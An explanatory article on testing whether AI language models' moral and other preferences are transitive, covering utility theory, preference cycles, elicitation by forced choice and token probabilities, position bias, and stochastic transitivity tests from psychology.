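# Transitivity of AI moral preferences and the problem of legitimate intransitivity

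## What transitivity is and why it is used to test a model's moral judgement

Comparisons are transitive if, whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A also ranks above C. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. Economists and philosophers have long asked whether people's preferences are transitive, and whether they ought to be. Researchers now ask the same about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people consult them on moral questions and let them make decisions with moral stakes. A model fails the test when its choices between pairs of options form a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

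Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate the problem with a bombing raid. Three possible targets would serve the military purpose equally well and differ only in the collateral damage. Striking target A would make civilians witness the deaths of enemy soldiers, which violates emotional care (concern for other people's feelings). Striking B would wreck an ally's tanks, which violates loyalty. Striking C would destroy an important religious site, which violates sanctity. Suppose a commander asks a model to compare the targets two at a time, and it answers that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The model may give a respectable reason for each answer, but the commander still can't identify the least objectionable target, because the model has judged each one worse than one of the others.

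### Why a ranking can have numbers and a cycle cannot

Logicians define the terms for such cases using a single relation, "at least as good as" (≽), which represents a chooser's preferences over a fixed set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses it to define strict preference and indifference. A chooser strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. For the bombing targets, the relation is "at least as wrong as", and the logic is the same.

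Completeness requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair of options, so the chooser must either rank one above the other or rank them equal. A sensible person may not have to meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better, which is different from thinking them exactly equal.

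Full transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. This is a demanding condition because it covers ties as well as strict preferences. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between each cup and the next, but may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Combined with the ties, that one strict preference makes the drinker's preferences intransitive.

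When preferences are complete, every failure of transitivity creates a cycle. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C but not A ≽ C, completeness implies C ≻ A, which closes the cycle. If the questions also rule out ties, every preference in the cycle is strict, as in the cycle among the three targets.

The practical importance of the two conditions is that together they let an observer replace a chooser's comparisons with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the higher number always marks the preferred one, with equal numbers for ties. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The proof takes a few lines:

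- Give each option a score: the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as.
- Suppose A ≽ B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. So A's score is no lower than B's.
- Suppose the preference is strict, A ≻ B. Then A counts itself and B does not count A, so A's score is higher.
- Completeness ensures that every pair is either strict or tied, so the scores never impose an order on two options that the chooser left unranked.

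In the other direction, numbers are themselves complete and transitive, so any preferences that match them must be too.

Each target's score is the number of targets, including itself, that it is at least as wrong as. If a model ranks A, B and C from most to least wrong, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. If it instead judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each target scores 2, so all three tie even though the model judged one target worse in every pair. No other scoring method can represent this cycle, because the scores would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself.

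A transitive set of answers doesn't show how much worse one target is than another, because scores of 100, 2 and 1 represent the ranking just as well as 3, 2 and 1. Measuring those differences requires further questions, usually about gambles.

### Checking answers without an answer key

An examiner can check a model's arithmetic against the right answers, but often has nothing to check its moral judgements against. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that outside extreme cases reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems of any complexity, so no definitive list of correct verdicts is available. In 52 of the 69 papers it surveyed on the moral competence of language models, researchers still compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. In 28, they included some check on whether the verdicts were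 consistent. Snoswell and his co-authors want the balance to shift towards consistency, which they count as one mark of a reasonable agent.

One might hope to make an answer key by polling people. Apart from the question of whose opinions should count, the poll can produce a cycle of its own. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, explains with three friends choosing a snack. It works equally well with three annotators and the bombing targets. Suppose their rankings, from most to least wrong, are these:

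| Annotator | Most wrong | Middle | Least wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Each annotator's judgements are transitive, yet two out of three annotators judge A worse than B, two out of three judge B worse than C, and two out of three judge C worse than A. A model that matched the majority verdict on every pair would get a perfect score against an answer key built from those verdicts, but its preferences would be cyclic.

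The alternative is to check whether a set of answers is consistent. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that if two experts give different answers on a test, they cannot both be entirely right, and an observer can know this without knowing the correct answers. If the experts agree, the observer can't rule anything out. Similarly, if a model's three verdicts form a cycle and the targets really do have an order of wrongness, at least one verdict is false, though the cycle doesn't show which. If there is no cycle, all three verdicts could still be false.

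Transitivity is one of several such self-checks. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) used another. It told models to reason within a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and posed three versions of each moral question. It then translated the replies into formal logic and looked for contradictions between them. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. This method can detect a model contradicting its stated principles, which a count of cycles cannot. But some apparent contradictions may come from the translation, which AI agents and human annotators carried out together. A transitivity test needs no translation because the model answers only "A" or "B".

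A transitivity test is also hard to pass by luck. Seven options form 21 pairs, which gives 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers. As Wasson and colleagues point out, only 5,040 of these (0.24%) are transitive. A model that chose at random in each pair would almost certainly produce a cycle.

Passing a transitivity test is therefore evidence that a model's answers have some structure, but not that the structure has anything to do with morality. A model that always judges the option with the longer description to be worse is perfectly transitive, because word count serves as its utility function. A model that takes a sound moral ranking and reverses every verdict is also perfectly transitive.

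*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that models with fewer cycles also tended to repeat their answers more reliably over ten samples, and it proposes transitivity as a proxy for this stability. But a model can be highly transitive without being accurate or consistent in other ways. When Mistral-7B judged which of two summaries was more coherent, its judgements contained no cycles in 95.1% of the five-summary sets examined. Yet they matched those of human annotators only 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give about half, and only 59.9% stayed the same when the order of the two summaries was changed. A bias toward the first option can even make a model appear transitive. If the evaluator always lists A before B and B before C, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank them A, B, C.

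Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model by rewarding moral arguments that the model itself judged to be good. After training, the model reversed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous moral scenarios when the order of the options was swapped, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy in matching fables to their morals also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and Gondara (2026) asked models several variants of financial questions and found that 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent. These results concern variants of a single question rather than cycles among several options, but the same caution applies to transitivity. Wasson et al. accept this limit in their own test, treating transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for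 attributing to a model the ability to weigh moral values.

### Preference, judgement and betterness

Whether transitivity is necessary depends on what is supposed to be transitive. Discussions of cycles often conflate a chooser's preferences, its judgements about what is better, and what is actually better.

A preference is a fact about the chooser. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks. The buyer may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The buyer need not have made a mistake about any of the cars, though many decision theorists would call these preferences irrational.

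A judgement about what is better, by contrast, can be true or false. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2014), Toby Handfield describes a simple picture in which some states of affairs are better than others, all things considered, and a rational agent tries to judge accurately which are better, then acts on that judgement. These judgements are meant to track betterness, a relation that holds between outcomes whether or not anybody has compared them.

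What a person prefers, what they judge to be better, and what is actually better can all differ. People sometimes prefer what they judge to be worse, and they sometimes judge wrongly. One could also hold that reasonable preferences can run in a circle even though betterness never does.

The evaluator of a language model observes only its choices, and none of the three directly. On the theory of "revealed preference", popular among economists, preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose, so completeness is guaranteed because the chooser always has to pick something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice. If they are right, a forced choice, which accepts only "A" or "B", may extract an answer where the model has no corresponding judgement. Wasson's team ask for a judgement, namely which situation is "morally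 worse", but they don't allow the answer that the two are equally bad. If three targets are in fact equally wrong, a model that picks arbitrarily from each pair can produce a cycle without having judged anything falsely.

If the answers do express judgements, however, whether a cycle among them contains an error depends on whether "better than" is transitive. Muñoz observes that almost everyone who writes about its transitivity endorses it, and that many think it trivial. They are right if the value of an outcome is a single number, for the same reason that no utility function fits a cycle. But value might have several dimensions, and a rule might count one outcome as better than another if it is better on most of them. That rule can produce a cycle exactly as the three annotators did, with dimensions in place of voters. Muñoz does not recommend the rule, which ignores how much better an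 outcome is on any dimension. The example shows only that betterness could be cyclic even if the value of each outcome on each dimension stays the same in every comparison.

A few philosophers think that the relation "better than" may be cyclic. Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good*, and Stuart Rachels rely on spectrum arguments, which use a series of cases where each seems better than the one before, yet the last seems worse than the first. Temkin does not consider these arguments decisive, and Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, maintains that they must fail.

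The dispute affects whether a model's cycles should count as errors. If betterness is transitive, so is "worse than", and a model that judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A has made at least one mistake. If betterness can be cyclic, all three judgements may be correct, in which case a model would be wrong to rank the same targets from worst to best.

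## How a model's preferences are elicited and its cycles counted

To look for cycles, an evaluator first has to turn a model's text into comparisons, usually through a forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, labelled "Option A" and "Option B". They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". Wasson and colleagues used the same format for their moral comparisons, labelling the two wrongs "Situation 1" and "Situation 2" and allowing only a number as the answer.

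Both teams asked the model every question twice, swapping the order of the two options the second time. Without the swap, an answer of "A" could reflect either the option itself or its position.

### Measuring a choice probability

A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so the evaluator needs a choice probability, which is how often the model picks one option of the pair over the other.

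The obvious way to get it is to ask repeatedly and count. Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, which makes 20 answers per pair across the two orders. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, to 1, so that answers came up with the model's own probabilities. (At temperature 0 a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, and repetition adds little.)

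Ten answers per pair is a small sample. An option that a model would pick 60% of the time in the long run still loses the majority in about one in six sets of ten answers. Such errors can produce cycles even when the model's long-run majorities are transitive. But larger samples require many queries. Five hundred options form 124,750 pairs, so collecting 20 answers for each pair would take about 2.5 million queries.

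Wasson and colleagues calculated choice probabilities directly from the model's output probabilities instead of sampling replies. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The team took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply and rescaled them to add up to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "2" has 0.38, for example, the choice probability for the first situation is 0.60/0.98, or about 61%. One query gives this figure with no sampling error, which is impossible in experiments on people.

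This method works only when the developer exposes the token probabilities. Wasson's team had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, and for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek they could see only the five most probable tokens. That limit probably had little effect, because "1" and "2" together held at least 98% of the probability, on average, in every model they tested.

It is less clear that the first token represents the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang et al., 2024) compared models' first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with the answers they then wrote. The two often disagreed, and the first-token readings were more sensitive to prompt format. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, and cautioned against relying on the first token alone. Both papers tested older models, and disagreement is most likely when a model tends to refuse or hedge, which Wasson's prompt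 left little room to do.

The method's main omission is reasoning. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so their first token begins the reasoning, not the answer. Wasson's team therefore switched reasoning off. An evaluator with the right access could let the model reason and then read the probability of the label, but that probability would depend on one particular chain, which may already have determined the answer. To learn how often the model reaches each answer, the evaluator has to return to repeated sampling and sample many chains.

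### Whether reasoning changes the answers

Turning reasoning on can make a model's preferences much more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from Mazeika's set and built a seven-step ladder around each one, with three less desirable versions below it and three more desirable ones above. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements in forced choices. If a model's preferences are coherent, moving up the ladder should never make a statement less likely to win. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this condition for 41.3% of the pairings of a ladder with a fixed statement with reasoning off, and for 58.6% with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, went from 25.3% to 58.2%. These figures are not cycle counts, but they are closely related, because a model that prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A, has a preference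 cycle.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite in an older generation of models. When they prompted ten models to reason step by step before judging which summary was more coherent, all ten became less transitive. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of five-summary sets without a cycle fell from 94.8% to 74.0%. They guess that the models applied different standards to different pairs when they wrote out their reasoning. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that developers have since trained models specifically to reason, but the tasks also differ, and nobody has run both tests on the same models.

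*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that turning on reasoning in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the average likelihood of choosing an action by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The number of cycles could still change, because individual answers can shift in opposite directions without moving the average, and a single reversed answer can create or remove a cycle.

Evaluators should also check that a model set to reason actually does so. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, set to low reasoning effort, produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls.

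### Counting cyclic triads

Suppose every pair of options has a winner. The smallest cycle involves three options, so the evaluator counts triads. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads among n options, which gives 10 for five options, 35 for the seven moral principles in Wasson's test, and 20,708,500 for Mazeika's 500 outcomes.

Each triad contains three comparisons, so its answers can form eight patterns. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that picked either option in every pair with equal probability would therefore produce cycles in a quarter of triads on average.

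Nobody has to inspect the triads one by one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940, which needs only the number of wins, w, for each option:

cyclic triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum over all options of w(w − 1)/2

The formula works because every transitive triad has exactly one option that beats the other two, while a cyclic triad has none. An option with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of options it defeats. Summing this over all options counts each transitive triad once, and the remaining triads are cyclic.

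This example uses five situations adapted from Wasson's vignettes. The answers are invented, and a "win" means the model judged the situation worse.

| Situation | Judged worse than | Wins | w(w − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks: a boy throws rocks at cows | Clothes, Exam, Curfew | 3 | 3 |
| Clothes: a man forbids his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved | Exam, Graffiti, Curfew | 3 | 3 |
| Exam: a student copies a classmate's answers | Graffiti, Curfew | 2 | 1 |
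| Graffiti: a woman spray-paints the courthouse steps | Rocks, Curfew | 2 | 1 |
| Curfew: a teenager ignores her parents' curfew | none | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8, so two of the 10 triads are cyclic. They are Rocks over Clothes over Graffiti over Rocks, and Rocks over Exam over Graffiti over Rocks. Both come from the same answer, and if the model had instead judged Rocks worse than Graffiti, its answers would form a perfect ranking in the order of the table.

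Five options are too few to distinguish a nearly perfect ranking from chance. Two cyclic triads out of ten is only slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin flips. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers over five options, 480 have two or fewer cyclic triads, so a model choosing at random would do at least this well 47% of the time. It would produce no cycles 12% of the time.

To compare results, Kendall and Babington Smith defined a "coefficient of consistency", which is one minus the number of cyclic triads divided by its maximum. For n options, the maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five options it is 5, so the example scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, but scores aren't directly comparable between sets of different sizes because, as Pokharel and colleagues show, the largest possible share of cyclic triads falls towards a quarter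 as n grows. Choosing by coin flip therefore scores 0.5 on average with five options and close to 0 with several hundred. The plain share of cyclic triads is easier to interpret because its chance level is always 25%.

Even if only 1% of the triads among 500 options were cyclic, there would be about 207,000 cycles.

If the evaluator has asked about every pair, any longer cycle will show up in the triad count as at least one cyclic triad. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cyclic triad, and if W beats Y, then W, Y and Z do. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles. It fails if nobody asked about W and Y, and Liu and colleagues point out that a four-option cycle can then go unnoticed.

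Large studies normally leave out some pairs. Pokharel and colleagues had models compare households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department, and asked about a random 40% of the pairs. A triad is complete only if all three of its pairs are asked about, which happens 6.4% of the time. The share of cycles among the complete triads is still an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads, provided that the selection of pairs doesn't depend on the answers. When fitting utilities, Mazeika and colleagues instead chose pairs that looked nearly tied. This refines a ranking efficiently, but a cycle rate based only on such pairs would be too high, because cycles tend to occur when options are nearly tied.

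A low cycle count in one run also doesn't guarantee the same ranking in the next. Of the three small models that Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets, but on two of those datasets its rankings agreed the least between runs.

### Counting with probabilities

So far each pair has had one winner, which the evaluator can get by taking the option with a choice probability above 50%. That treats a 51% preference like a 99% one. The alternative is to compute the chance that a triad comes out cyclic if the model answers each of its three questions once. Write p(xy) for the probability that the model picks x over y. If the answers are independent, the chance of a cycle is

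p(xy)p(yz)p(zx) + p(yx)p(zy)p(xz)

with one term for each direction. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triads at random and reported the probability of a cycle, which fell as models grew larger. A few cases show how the formula behaves:

| Favoured choices | Strength of each | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| x over y, y over z, x over z | 60% | 24% |
| x over y, y over z, x over z | 90% | 9% |
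| x over y, y over z, z over x | 60% | 28% |
| x over y, y over z, z over x | 90% | 73% |

A model with a transitive ranking that it follows 60% of the time produces cycles at a rate of 24%. A model whose majority choices form a cycle, each also made 60% of the time, produces them at a rate of 28%. The cycle rate therefore mostly reflects how decisive a model is, and telling noise from cyclic preferences requires further statistical tests.

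### Position effects

Counting cyclic triads can't detect a model that always picks whichever option comes first. If the evaluator always lists the five situations in the order of the table, Rocks comes first in all four of its pairs, Clothes in three, Exam in two, Graffiti in one and Curfew in none. The wins are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the formula gives 10 − (6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0 cyclic triads. The resulting ranking is perfectly transitive, but it reflects the order of the table rather than the model's moral preferences.

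Listing every pair in the opposite order would reverse the ranking, which would still contain no cycles. If the evaluator instead randomized the order of each pair, the same model would appear to choose at random, with a quarter of its triads cyclic on average. Only asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results reveals that the model is choosing by position, because every choice probability is then exactly 50%.

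Real models do this some of the time. In pairs where neither option was a clear favourite, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They argue that the habit is a way to express indifference when the format forbids saying so. Their example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money:

| Sum offered | Choice with the money listed first | Choice with the car listed first |
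|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

At $1,000 and $10,000 the model has a clear preference that doesn't depend on the order. At $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders. The team also found that, across many models, a utility function predicted held-out choices considerably better when they averaged the two orders. Averaging turns "always A" into a 50% choice probability.

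This is good evidence that a position effect can coexist with real preferences, and that averaging is the right way to treat it. The evidence that models use "A" to *mean* "indifferent" is weaker. If GPT-4o had a constant bias towards "A" that a strong preference could overcome and a weak one couldn't, it would answer exactly as in the table, even if it slightly preferred the car to $3,000. Huang's results fit this simpler account. Across ten models and 20 moral dilemmas, the effects of wording and position were largest where a model was nearly undecided and vanished where it was decided. Huang models this as a fixed push added to the model's underlying stance. If the push is equally strong in both orders, the averaged choice probability is above 50% exactly when the stance favours the option. Averaging therefore recovers the direction of even a slight preference, provided the probabilities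 are measured precisely enough.

Swapping the options also cancels any bias towards the label "A", since the first option is always labelled "A". With yes-or-no questions, Huang found that some models still tended to approve whatever the question proposed, even after the order and labels were balanced. That bias doesn't apply to a choice between two wrongs, because neither option is an affirmative answer.

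Another option is to let the model state its decision in its own words. Huang did this and used two other models to classify the replies. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Free replies remove the labels, but the prompt still has to describe one course of action before the other.

### Ties and incomparable options

Averaging a model's choices across both orders of the options helps to detect a missing preference, but a forced choice can't show why it is missing. The model has to pick one option whether it regards two wrongs as equally bad or as incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they aren't equal.

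If the model has no preference in at least two of a triad's three pairs and picks at random in those pairs, the chance of a cycle is one in four. Across Wasson's seven violations, random picks would almost certainly produce at least one cycle. A model that broke ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, would produce none.

Small improvements to one option can help distinguish equal value from incomparability. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $3,500. If it prefers more money to less, it can't value the car the same as both sums. Either the car and the money are incomparable for it, or its bias towards "A" is hiding a preference. Mazeika's three sums are too far apart to determine which explanation is right.

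Offering a model a neutral answer can show how much a forced choice hides. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. This makes it hard to treat the forced ranking as a straightforward measure of how GPT-4o values lives. It doesn't establish that the model values all lives equally, since a model trained to avoid ranking nationalities would also choose the neutral answer whenever it could.

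*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on abstract comparisons between 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let the models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of the total, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-405B, discarding them raised the correlation between its stated ranking of values and the ranking implied by its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7, which suggests that at least some of its forced answers about values were close to arbitrary.

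Wasson's team looked for signs of indifference in the first-token probabilities. Gemini sometimes assigned probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. The prompt had told Gemini to respond with only a number, so these low probabilities mainly show that it follows instructions.

Allowing ties also changes the count. A model that can't detect small differences may rate A and B equally bad, and B and C equally bad, but A worse than C. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) counts such triads as inconsistent, which raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads among four options from two to four. "Cannot compare" needs different treatment, because two options can each be incomparable with a third even when one of them is worse than the other. An evaluator who offers a single "no preference" answer for both ties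 and incomparability can't tell which of these triads are violations.

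## Statistical tests that separate a cycle from noise

A model that produces cyclic triads may have one ranking and depart from it at random, or it may switch between several rankings. Its majority choices may also form a cycle. Counting the triads can't distinguish these cases. Psychologists faced the same problem in experiments on people, and evaluators have borrowed their tests.

The number of cycles means little by itself. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who ranks 102 shapes by the numbers printed on them, from 101 down to 0, except for one stray answer. If that answer puts 0 above 2, it creates one cycle. If it puts 0 above 101, it creates 100, one through each shape in between.

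Their experiment shows that counting cycles can mislead. Eighteen students chose between gambles from three sets of five. Each student answered every pair 20 times, giving 200 triads per set. One student's answers were cyclic in 49 of the 200, about as many as coin flips would produce, yet the choice frequencies fit transitive preferences that vary over time exactly. Another student had only 29 cycles in one set, but the frequencies there could not plausibly have come from such preferences.

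Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) found a similar mismatch in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study that used a numerical index to classify 18 of its 30 participants as intransitive. When they reanalysed the study with a formal comparison of hypotheses, those that permit cycles came out best for only seven people, and nine cases remained undecided.

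The alternative to counting is to test what transitive preferences imply about choice probabilities. As before, p(xy) is the probability that the chooser picks x over y.

### One ranking with errors

Suppose the chooser has a single ranking and sometimes errs. The weak utility model requires only that the ranking wins each majority:

p(xy) ≥ 1/2 whenever x ranks above y

Weak stochastic transitivity is the same idea applied to each triad. If p(xy) and p(yz) are both at least 1/2, then p(xz) must be too. The two versions can differ only when some probability is exactly 1/2.

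This is a lenient standard, since following the ranking 51% of the time is enough. The high certainty model, which Wasson and colleagues also tested, raises the threshold:

p(xy) ≥ 0.9 whenever x ranks above y

A chooser with a transitive ranking will still fail this test if it is torn between two nearly equal wrongs, so the test measures decisiveness as well as transitivity.

Strong stochastic transitivity compares the probabilities with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. If p(xy) and p(yz) are both at least 1/2, then

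p(xz) ≥ the larger of p(xy) and p(yz)

Strong stochastic transitivity assumes that x and z should be easier to tell apart than either neighbouring pair because they are further apart in the ranking. People often violate this reasonable-sounding assumption. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells L. J. Savage's example of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child would always take a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but still can't decide between the bicycle with a bell and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to always choose the bicycle with a bell over the pony.

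The same thing happens when there is a right answer. In a 1969 experiment that He and Natenzon describe, people saw pairs of rectangles and picked the one they thought was larger. They picked a slightly larger rectangle over a smaller one of similar shape 85% of the time. They picked it only 67% of the time over a rectangle with the same smaller area but a very different shape. They were evenly split between the two smaller rectangles, so strong stochastic transitivity would have required at least 85% in the second comparison too.

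Moral comparisons probably work the same way. Two thefts that differ only in the sum stolen are easier to rank than a theft and an insult. He and Natenzon therefore favour moderate stochastic transitivity, a condition of intermediate strength that people usually satisfy. It requires p(xz) to exceed the smaller of p(xy) and p(yz), unless all three are equal.

### Several rankings drawn at random

A chooser may also hold several rankings and switch among them from one choice to the next. Under the mixture of orderings, each ranking has a fixed probability of being used, and p(xy) is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. The chooser follows the current ranking without error, so all the variation in its choices comes from switching.

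Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The probability of drawing a ranking that does both of the first two things is at least p(xy) + p(yz) − 1, because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. So p(xz) can't be lower than that, which gives the triangle inequality:

p(xy) + p(yz) − p(xz) ≤ 1

The triangle inequality has to hold for any three options in any order. With up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy it always fit some mixture of rankings, but larger sets need further conditions. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) puts the total at 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. Wasson and colleagues, who had seven options, avoided the inequalities. They listed all 5,040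 rankings and had a computer search for probabilities on those rankings that would reproduce the 21 observed choice probabilities.

A mixture can produce a majority cycle even when every ranking in it is transitive. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with one chooser's rankings in place of the three annotators'. *Transitivity of Preferences* gives the example of a dissertation adviser who always picks the nearer of two meeting places. She teaches beside the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. From nearest to furthest, her rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, and she uses each a third of the time.

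| Choice | Rankings that lead to it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | ABC, CAB | 2/3 |
| B over C | ABC, BCA | 2/3 |
| C over A | BCA, CAB | 2/3 |

Her student sees a cycle, even though her preferences are transitive on any given day. If she drew a new ranking for each question, one answer to each of the three questions would form a cycle a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other), compared with a quarter of the time for coin flips.

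The adviser's probabilities are also at the limit of what a mixture can produce, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum the triangle inequality allows. If the chooser makes each choice in the cycle with probability q, the inequality becomes q + q − (1 − q) ≤ 1, so q can be at most 2/3. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each therefore can't be switching between transitive rankings.

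### Where the hypotheses disagree

The table applies the four main hypotheses to some possible choice probabilities.

| p(xy) | p(yz) | p(xz) | Weak utility | High certainty | Strong transitivity | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fails |
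| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Wasson and colleagues show that the weak utility model doesn't imply a mixture of rankings, using a chooser who picks x over y with probability 1, y over z with probability 1, and x over z with probability 1/2. No majority choice contradicts the ranking xyz, so the weak utility model holds. But in a mixture, someone who always picks x over y and y over z draws only rankings that put x above z, and would never pick z over x. The probabilities therefore violate the triangle inequality, since 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. Replacing 1/2 with 0.51 removes the tie, and the probabilities still fit the weak utility model but no mixture.

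Their example of the reverse is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Here z beats x 60% of the time, which completes a majority cycle and rules out the weak utility model. The sum in the triangle inequality is only 0.8, so the inequality holds and a mixture can produce these probabilities.

The row with 1, 1 and 0.9 may be more surprising, because no mixture fits it even though it describes a chooser with one ranking who errs on only one pair, 10% of the time. An AI model that fails the mixture test may therefore still have a ranking but make errors at uneven rates, so an evaluator should check the weak utility model before concluding that the AI's preferences have no order.

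The mixture is the more restrictive of the two hypotheses. According to the 2010 paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, about 12% of all possible choice probabilities among five options fit the weak utility model, 5% fit a mixture, and 3% fit both.

Both kinds of disagreement occurred among the 18 students. One student's majority choices on one set of gambles were perfectly transitive, but the choice frequencies significantly violated the mixture model. Another student had a significant majority cycle, but frequencies compatible with the model. Regenwetter and colleagues caution that chance would produce about as many significant results in 54 data sets. They recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a test of individual preferences, because a chooser like the adviser fails it without ever having an intransitive preference. The weak utility model is still the right test for an evaluator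 who wants to know whether one ranking can summarize what a model usually chooses.

### What a good fit to a mixture leaves open

Choice probabilities that fit a mixture don't prove that the preferences behind them were transitive. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, constructs two imaginary people who compare A, B and C in each of 100 sessions:

- One person's answers follow the ranking ABC in 33 sessions, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34.
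- The other's form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 66 sessions and the opposite cycle in 34.

Two respondents can each pick A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time, even though one never gives a cyclic set of answers and the other always does. Both also satisfy the triangle inequality.

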